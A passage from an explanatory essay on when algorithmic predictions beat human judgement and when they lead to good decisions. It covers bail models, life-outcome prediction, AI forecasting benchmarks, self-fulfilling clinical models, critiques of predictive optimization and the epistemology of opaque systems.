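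The study's best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the model's predictions replace the judges' choices altogether. Failures to appear in court ("crime" in the study's shorthand) would fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or the number jailed would fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between judges, because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. In practice, judges often override risk scores, so the gains from giving them a score could be quite different.

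In the 2017 working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results in national data. They also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as the researchers in Dawes's example had fitted a formula to the judgements of people assessing students. They concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. A defendant's demeanour at the hearing, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance mentions as a possible influence, could be such noise, though judges may regard it as a broken leg, a decisive fact that the program lacks.

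### Predicting how lives turn out

The bail program had to predict one event, usually within months. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would look years later. The data covered 4,242 families, most of them in large US cities, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, such as being unable to pay the rent. They could use any method to predict these outcomes for the other families.

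The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everybody. A perfect prediction would score 1, and one no better than the average would score 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The organisers also built a simple benchmark from three variables about the mother at the child's birth and one earlier measure related to the outcome. The best entries used thousands of variables and modern machine learning but were only slightly better than this benchmark.

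One explanation is that later events decide much of what happens. A parent may lose a job when a factory closes, and no data from the child's first nine years could reveal that. Another is that the survey did not cover what mattered, such as a devoted teacher, or measured it badly. In either case, a better method applied to the same data would not help. A third is that a few thousand families are too few to learn from when there are thousands of variables. In that case, more families would help. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed members of 40 of the families and found reasons to think that both the limits of what the survey recorded and the small number of families contribute to the error.

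Poor technique seems the least likely explanation, because the teams used many different methods but tended to make their largest errors on the same families. This suggests a limit in the data they shared, though it does not show whether a larger study would have had the same limit.

*AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* is sceptical of predictions about individuals in general. It summarises the research behind *Against Predictive Optimization*, in which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues identified 47 real applications, selected the eight most consequential, such as hiring and child-protection screening, and found that all seven published criticisms they checked applied to every one. This is a good reason to doubt developers who promise accurate and fair decisions, but it does not show that people would decide better. The Fragile Families Challenge did not compare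 the programs with human forecasters, and a social worker with the same files might have done worse than the four-variable benchmark, as the earlier research on formulas would suggest. The bail program could also be useful without predicting most defendants' behaviour well, because it only had to find a small group who were much riskier than the judges had realised.

### Forecasting world events

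Until recently, people seemed to be better than AI systems at forecasting elections, wars and prices. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments over several years. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so no system can have seen them in training. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

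ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3²) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't. A lower average is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts the average into a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that 0.09 becomes 70, 0.25 becomes 50, and a perfect score of 0 becomes 100.

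Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also did not differ significantly from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and Cassi AI's system now ranked above them on market questions. These results don't establish parity, because there may be too few data to detect a real gap.

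The human forecasts are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer.

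Its other objection is that participants can copy the market price. For each market question, they see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price is already a good forecast, and one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index. In August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat it without the correction, and it is reasonable to test them that way because others had already singled them out. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always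 saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Much of ordinary models' apparent forecasting skill may therefore come from the people who set the price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems. Bots compete with ten paid professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the tournament for early 2026, 173 bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals on 99 of the questions.

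For questions with a fixed set of answers, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. It is essentially 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability minus that of the professionals'. If the professionals gave the right answer 80% and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.8), or about −29. A score of zero means the two did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores for every season in which professionals took part.

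| Tournament | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have had a small lead or the bots a smaller one. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and led on numerical ones (3.47), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Choosing a good bot also matters. In the summer tournament, a combination of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did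 so in summer.

A bot also won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, its developer spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on the bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and all the questions resolved within about four months. This result and the tournaments against professionals suggest that the best specialised systems are roughly equal to very good human forecasters on short-range questions. They give much less reason to rely on an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same questions.

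These systems seem to do well for much the same reasons as Meehl's formulas, although they work from news and documents as well as tables. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can look up how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a forecast. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. *Tetlock Among the Machines* also reports that such systems sometimes misapply probability and are overconfident in their reasoning.

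### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions that must hold, however confident the expert is. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

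Their hypothesis fits the older studies well. A psychologist predicting whether a patient will relapse works from weak cues and may never learn what happened. A formula can detect a weak relationship across hundreds of records and apply it consistently, which is why Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to do better there. Bail judges face the same problems, and selective labels make them worse. A judge who jails someone needlessly never finds out, because the defendant had no chance to return for trial voluntarily.

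The Fragile Families results suggest that the first condition applies to programs too. The teams had exact outcomes for about two thousand families to learn from, but these helped little where the cues were weak. Weather is far more regular, and forecasts can be checked within days, which helps explain why both human forecasters and AI models do well. Programs that predict protein structures also have physical regularities and many solved examples to learn from, and those that read breast scans can learn from biopsy results. Prompt feedback is useful only if it is accurate. The developers of the first Epic sepsis program had plenty of recorded outcomes, but these were based on billing codes, which were a poor guide to who had sepsis.

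World events are the hardest case for the hypothesis. Political and economic questions are irregular and take weeks or months to resolve, yet superforecasters and the best bots both do well on them. Part of the explanation is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas superforecasters mostly work by slow analysis, starting from how often similar things have happened, and track their own accuracy. Developers of AI systems can also shorten the wait for feedback by having bots forecast past events, which people can't do once they know the outcome. As the Hindustan Times explains, developers can give a bot only the information available before an event, have it forecast that event, and repeat the exercise with different instructions as often as they like.

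Practice on past events may help less when conditions change quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both top human forecasters and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they start from historical rates of change. Some of the experts it cites see no special problem, since the advances are related and the repeated errors may amount to a single mistake. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting several years ahead, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

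## Does an accurate prediction show which action is best?

A system that forecasts better than people gives a better idea of what will happen, but someone making a decision also needs to know what difference each option would make. Sometimes the forecast is enough. In an example Liu and colleagues borrow from an earlier paper by Kleinberg and others, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and people already know it will keep them dry. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and how the same patient would do without it, because the drug may change the outcome.

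### Risk and effect

Let X stand for what the doctor knows about a patient, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. A predictive model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of survival among patients like this one, given whatever treatment such patients happened to receive. Now let Y(1) be the outcome the patient would have with a particular treatment, and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on patients like this one is

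P(Y(1) = 1 | X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X).

If 70% of a group of patients would survive with a treatment and 60% without it, the treatment raises their survival rate by 10 percentage points. Other patients might have a 90% chance of surviving either way. Their forecast is better, but the treatment doesn't improve their chance of survival.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect by comparing different patients, and the comparison is fair only if the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike. A randomised trial achieves this by assigning treatment by chance. Researchers who use ordinary records have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They also need some treated and some untreated patients of each kind. If doctors always treated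 patients of one kind, more records from the same hospitals would not show how those patients do without treatment.

One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than those without it, although asthma is a reason for extra concern. Wang and colleagues explain that hospitals were more likely to put patients with asthma in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. Suppose 5% of them did badly with intensive care and 25% would have done badly without it. The model's prediction of 5% is accurate for patients with asthma who continue to get intensive care. But if a hospital sent them home because of that prediction, their risk would rise to 25%.

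The same problem arises for the person wondering whether to leave her job. Even if people with her skills who quit usually find new work within three months, many of them may have quit because they already had an offer. The three-month figure could therefore greatly underestimate how long she would take to find work if she quit without one.

Organisations that can't help everyone often help the people at highest risk. This does the most good only if those people also benefit most. A student may be almost certain to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that scored people on unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need it. Those with the highest scores had to attend employment and training services. When a local office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it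 chose among them at random, so researchers could compare similar people with and without the services at several levels of risk. People with moderate scores benefited most. More accurate scores would not have solved this, because the time someone was likely to spend on benefit was a poor guide to how much the services would help. An organisation may still have good moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more.

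Liu and colleagues also cite a formal result that prediction alone is adequate for choosing whom to help if and only if some action improves the outcome for everybody. Carrying an umbrella in the rain comes close to meeting this condition, but few medical treatments or social programmes do.

### How a harmful model can pass its test

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital that keeps checking the model's accuracy after adopting it can still miss such mistakes, or even be misled by the checks.

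The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, the hospital decides to reserve the treatment for patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the hospital now treats only the patients who gain nothing from it.

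The example has no survival figures, so those below are invented to show the arithmetic. Of 200 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Slow-growing: survivors out of 100 | Fast-growing: survivors out of 100 | Overall survival | AUC |
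|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: hospital treats everyone | 70 | 40 | 55% | 0.65 |
| After: hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 45% | 0.75 |

Because the model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of those who died who had the lower one. Before the change, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 90 who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was (0.636 + 0.667) / 2, or about 0.65. After the change, the shares were 70 of 90 and 80 of 110, and the AUC was about 0.75. The AUC rose even though twenty more people died within six months, because withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helped widened the difference in survival between the two groups, which made patients easier to rank.

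Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if acting on its predictions leaves some group of patients worse off than under the earlier policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Their main result is that a substantial class of models is both. They prove this for a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. They assume that the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only the group with the higher score, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that each group contains some patients with each outcome.

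When the hospital treats patients with good prognoses, the model is self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't reduce either group's chance of a good outcome. The model is harmful if the new policy takes away a treatment that was working. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so even excellent results at other hospitals would not rule out this kind of harm.

A policy that helps patients can also lower a model's score. Suppose a hospital has been giving no preventive treatment, and 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. It starts treating the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall from 40 to 20. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to about 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that took the lower score as evidence of failure would abandon a policy that had prevented 20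 heart attacks.

Under Van Amsterdam and colleagues' assumptions, a change in the AUC can still show whether the model did harm, but only to someone who also knows the earlier policy and the new rule.

| Earlier policy | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Stop treating patients at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
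| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Stop treating patients with a poor prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling models could arise without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals, where doctors rarely treat everyone or no one and models use many facts at once. But doctors treating small cell lung cancer do use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid over-treating patients who have a poor outlook. That is sensible if the treatment would not help those patients, but a poor outlook does not show that it wouldn't.

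Calibration is more informative here. The tumour model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving, because 40% of them had survived with radiotherapy. After the hospital stopped giving them radiotherapy, only 20% survived, so the prediction was no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because a calibrated model predicts each group's old survival rate, and if that prediction is still correct afterwards, the rate has not changed.

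They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the hospital had instead used the same predictions to treat only the fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 55% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In this example, the same accurate predictions could support two opposite rules, one of which would lead to twenty more deaths.

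### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. As Liu and colleagues point out, telling someone he is at risk of a heart attack may lead him to change how he lives, which changes the risk. The influence can also make a prediction come true. Wang and colleagues note that a lender may charge a borrower more if its model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra cost makes the loan harder to repay.

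Much of this research concerns what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its earlier versions have influenced. In the heart attack example, suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first version predicts a 40% risk for the high-risk group, so the hospital treats them and only 20% have heart attacks. A version retrained on these patients predicts a 20% risk for the same group, so the hospital stops treating them and the rate returns to 40%. If the developers retrain the model each year, the hospital will keep starting and stopping treatment, even though each version accurately describes the patients in its training data.

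Once retrained, the tumour model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, which is now correct. Their prognosis looks even worse than before, so the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy. The model has become stable, well calibrated and better at ranking patients, but patients are still dying because of the policy. Recent records will also contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy, so nobody can learn from those records that it used to work. Retraining is a common remedy when a model's accuracy declines, but here it would hide the evidence of harm.

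Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each available treatment. Such a model would have given a patient with a fast-growing tumour two figures, 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it, which would have made the right choice clear. Building one requires trial data or strong assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did. Wang and colleagues add that collecting suitable data can take years because a lender, for example, has to wait to see who repays. They also note that results from one place may not apply in another. A developer who can sell the same model everywhere has little reason to do this work unless customers ask for it.

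### Accurate about the wrong thing

A model may also accurately predict something that only stands in for what its users care about. The best-known case is a health-cost algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Many US health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol in programmes that give extra care to those who need it most. According to Liu and colleagues, widely used tools predict how much a patient's care will cost, because billing records contain costs and people assume that sicker patients cost more. Wang and colleagues list Optum's ImpactPro as one such tool.

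The assumption held less well for Black patients, who typically had lower costs than white patients with similar health needs because they faced more barriers to getting care. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of treatment next year and the other only $6,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicted both costs exactly would rank her as less in need of help. The algorithm appeared well calibrated for both racial groups when evaluators checked it against costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found significant racial disparities when they checked it against more direct measures of health. Checking it against the costs of more patients would not have revealed these disparities.

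Hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so costs are what they have, and Liu and colleagues do not regard the choice of costs as simple carelessness. Sometimes an organisation can pay to collect a better measure. In diabetes research, for example, doctors' diagnoses differ from blood test results because some people with diabetes have not been diagnosed. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which adding health insurance data made a model worse at predicting who actually had the disease. In other cases no good measure exists. A company can predict how much an applicant will sell, but that leaves out whether he will be polite to customers and get along with colleagues, and the company still has to decide how much each of these matters.

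Even with a corrected target, a model of risk does not predict the effect of an action. If the care programmes had selected patients by a perfect measure of illness, they would have enrolled the sickest people, who are not necessarily the people extra care would help most.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine these problems into a general argument against what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes a program that grades essays by imitating past graders, because it doesn't predict the future. It also excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules for welfare, because it doesn't use machine learning.

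Four of their seven objections are familiar by now: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may be a poor stand-in, the new cases may differ from the old, and people's lives are hard to predict. Another concerns differences between groups. If two groups have different rates of rearrest, for example, a calibrated score can't also guarantee that people who would not be rearrested are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups. Because this is a mathematical result, better data does not remove the conflict.

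They also argue that people need a way to challenge decisions, which requires explanations, access to the data, and staff to hear appeals. Providing these would use up much of the money automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data that they could not correct.

The last objection is that people change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their own kidneys. This was one of the reasons the proposal was rejected.

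Wang and colleagues apply all seven objections to all eight of their systems, but they describe the evidence for most of the 56 combinations as partial or circumstantial, including all seven for one life-insurance system. They attribute the weak evidence largely to developers' secrecy and a lack of published research. If they are right, this supports their proposal that developers should have to justify a system before using it, because developers hold the information outsiders would need to assess it. But partial evidence from eight systems is a weak basis for presuming that every new one will fail.

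Wang and colleagues also dispute how many decisions are like the umbrella. Kleinberg and others had argued that such decisions are common, with hip and knee replacement as their main example. Someone who dies within a year of the operation endures the pain of recovery but gets little benefit. Kleinberg and others estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four in five of the people turned away would lose out because of a wrong prediction. But that count leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much people in each group would gain from surgery and how they feel about the risk, and a model that predicts who will die includes neither. So even the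 main example from Kleinberg and others supports the central claim of *Against Predictive Optimization*.

### Compared with what?

An organisation that rejects a flawed model still has to make decisions. Liu and colleagues call what it would do without a model the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang. In the housing-voucher programmes that Johnson and Zhang studied, officials ranked applicants by categories loosely based on ideas about the deserving poor, local ties and health. Nobody had designed these categories to achieve any particular result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are often crude and untested, and that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased.

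Most of these objections apply to people too. A caseworker who investigates the families she considers most dangerous is also acting on an estimate of risk, with incomplete information, and families may find her reasoning just as hard to challenge. The fair comparison is therefore between the model and whatever the organisation would do without it. Decades of research comparing formulas with experts suggest that the model will often predict better.

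However, that research mostly compared predictions, not what happened to people after someone acted on them, so it can't show that people would be better off if a model were adopted. Models don't always predict better, either. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. A simple formula using two facts about the defendant was nearly as accurate, although COMPAS had access to 137.

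An organisation also has more than two options. When US states had too few COVID-19 vaccines, they prioritised groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking each person by predicted risk of death. The public could understand and debate these categories, and people could plan ahead. For research grants or college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would at least make clear how little anyone can predict. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative is worse, so they disagree with defenders of these models partly about who has to make the comparison. It is reasonable to require the developer or the agency to make it when the decision is whether to detain someone or investigate a family. Wang and colleagues agree that a model used to decide who sees an advertisement for a holiday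 needs much less justification.

### Evaluating predictions as interventions

Liu and colleagues propose a way to make this comparison directly. They describe the use of a model as a chain in which facts about a person (X) produce a risk score (R), which influences a decision (D), which affects an outcome (Y). Ordinary testing compares the scores with outcomes in old records. Liu and colleagues want organisations to treat introducing a model as an intervention, like a new drug, and test whether it improves outcomes. This can reveal failures that an accuracy test would miss, such as staff ignoring the scores or acting on them in unhelpful ways.

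One of their examples is an advising programme that used student data. In a six-year randomised trial in which Georgia State University took part, the programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. As with the alert at Stanford Hospital, the result reflects the data and the advice together, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether judges saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score predicting whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released. Seeing the score had a negligible overall effect on judges' decisions and made little difference to what defendants went on to do. Judges were somewhat more lenient towards women when they saw it. The trial doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate, because even perfect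 scores would have achieved little if judges made nearly the same decisions without them.

This difficulty remains when a tool predicts effects instead of risks. In a large pilot study of services for unemployed people, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each client, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

Wisconsin also gave schools a score for each student's risk of dropping out. An observational study, which is weaker evidence than a trial, found little or no effect on students' success. The state gave teachers too little guidance on interpreting the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The same researchers found that information about schools and districts worked as well as individual scores for deciding where to direct help. More accurate scores would probably have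 made little difference.

A trial's design can affect its result. Liu and colleagues warn that judges who see a score for only some cases may pay less attention to it than if they always saw it, so the Dane County trial may have underestimated the effect of regular use. People who know they are in a trial may also follow a tool more carefully than they normally would. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. In the invented cancer example, a large enough trial of this kind would have found survival of about 45% with the model and 55% without it. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also report that guidance from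 US and European medicines regulators concentrated on monitoring predictive performance, which could have missed the harm in the cancer example.

An organisation can also compare spending on a model with other uses of the money. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work and a case study of unemployment prediction in Germany that found that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than targeting it better.

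## Can we be justified in believing a system whose workings nobody can follow?

A randomised trial can show that a model helps patients even if nobody can explain how the model produces its scores. Some philosophers think a doctor still has no good reason to believe such a score, because she can't say what supports it. Others reply that she doesn't understand how her own eyesight works either, yet is right to believe what she sees.

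The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of this condition, opacity, in 2009. Under his definition, quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. Humphreys contrasted computation with mathematical proof. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check every calculation behind a simulation or a neural network, the kind of program used in most recent AI systems.

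Opacity is relative to a person. A risk score may be opaque to a nurse only because the vendor keeps the formula secret, and she could learn it if the vendor released it. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone who could never know all the relevant elements, given the limits of human thought. Boge and Grünke call it fundamentally opaque if nobody could know them all. A large neural network is opaque even to its developers, so secrecy isn't the main problem. They can print out every number in it, but they can't tell from the printout which numbers mattered for a particular answer, or why.

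### Transparency or a good record

One response is to demand transparency. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and she has reason to think that account is correct. Durán (2026) describes this view in *Beyond Transparency* before offering an alternative.

In 2020, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system links diseases, genes and drugs in a graph that people can inspect. The graph showed that baricitinib acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells and on signals involved in inflammation. It also gave reasons to prefer baricitinib to several other drugs that act on the same protein.

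For programs with no such graph, researchers have built tools that explain individual predictions. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the program's behaviour on inputs similar to the case being explained. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Such tools can reveal that a program with a good test score uses a shortcut. For example, one program that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves was relying on the snow in the background.

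But the explanation in the husky case shows only how the program works. People also need zoology to know that snow is a bad way to identify a wolf. Durán argues that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. This seems right about the functions alone, but it is too strong as an objection to transparency in general. The baricitinib graph gave biologists a claim about proteins that they could compare with what they already knew, and that knowledge could then support the output.

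The alternative is reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate it with a novice and an expert birdwatcher who both correctly name a rare flycatcher. The novice is guessing, whereas the expert has learned to recognise the species. Only the expert's belief is justified, although she couldn't describe what her brain did to identify the bird. A program trained on millions of bird photographs could give a justified answer in the same way.

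Durán's version, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. This must be a tendency across an appropriate range of cases, so a lucky run of correct answers is not enough. People judge whether a system has this tendency from "reliability indicators", most of which they can examine without following the computation.

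He sorts the indicators into three types. To contrast his view with transparency, he uses the example of a program that Wu and Zhang built in 2016, which sorted about 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features.

| Type of indicator | What it includes | The face program |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, testing, error rates, tolerance of new conditions, past successes and failures of the method | AUC of 0.954, with similar results after its developers changed its design |
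| Scientific practice | Sound concepts and theories, expert knowledge of the subject | Treats criminality as something visible in a face, though it depends on laws and social conditions |
| Social assessment | Replication, debate among researchers, fit with accepted knowledge | Its developers' "law of normality for faces of non-criminals" has no basis in what researchers know about crime |

The AUC means that in about 95% of pairs with one face from each group, the program gave the face from the "criminal" group the higher score. Durán misreads it as meaning that the program classified about 95% of faces correctly. The result is striking either way. Wu and Zhang also retrained the program with the two labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But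 the difference could have been in how people posed or who took the pictures, and no measure of accuracy on the same collection could rule that out. The second row of the table shows why it would be a mistake to trust the program on the basis of the first row alone.

Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator should have. He accepts that they come in degrees, can conflict, and matter more for some systems than for others, so two careful people could look at the same indicators and disagree. Under his definition, a person is also justified in believing a reliable program even if she has never heard of any test of it. That doesn't help a hospital choose a program, because the hospital doesn't yet know which ones are reliable and needs the indicators as evidence.

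### Reliable on which questions?

Engineers reused some of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which had worked well, in Ariane 5. About 37 seconds into the new rocket's first flight in 1996, a number for horizontal velocity became too large for the space the software had set aside for it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which made the number larger than it had ever been before. Durán uses the case to discuss rare but serious errors, which Humphreys thought could discredit a system. The case also shows that a system's good record covers only the conditions it has already faced. Transparency could have helped here, since formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found the fault.

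Every claim that a system is reliable depends on a choice of cases, known as the reference class, and different choices can give very different answers. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers someone who can't see a picture and has only an image program's output as evidence that it contains a dog. The program may have been right more than 90% of the time on its developers' test images. But over every possible image, most of which would look like static, it would nearly always be wrong. Such programs can also fail on realistic images. In one experiment Buijsman cites, a program recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses when researchers rotated them, for example labelling an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

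Average accuracy can also mislead when it is measured on the cases a program is actually used on. Buijsman mentions programs that judged a person's gender from a photograph with about 99% accuracy for white men, but only 65.3% for the group they did worst on. If 80% of users were white men and everyone else belonged to that worst group, overall accuracy would be about 92%, which is too low for the white men and much too high for everyone else.

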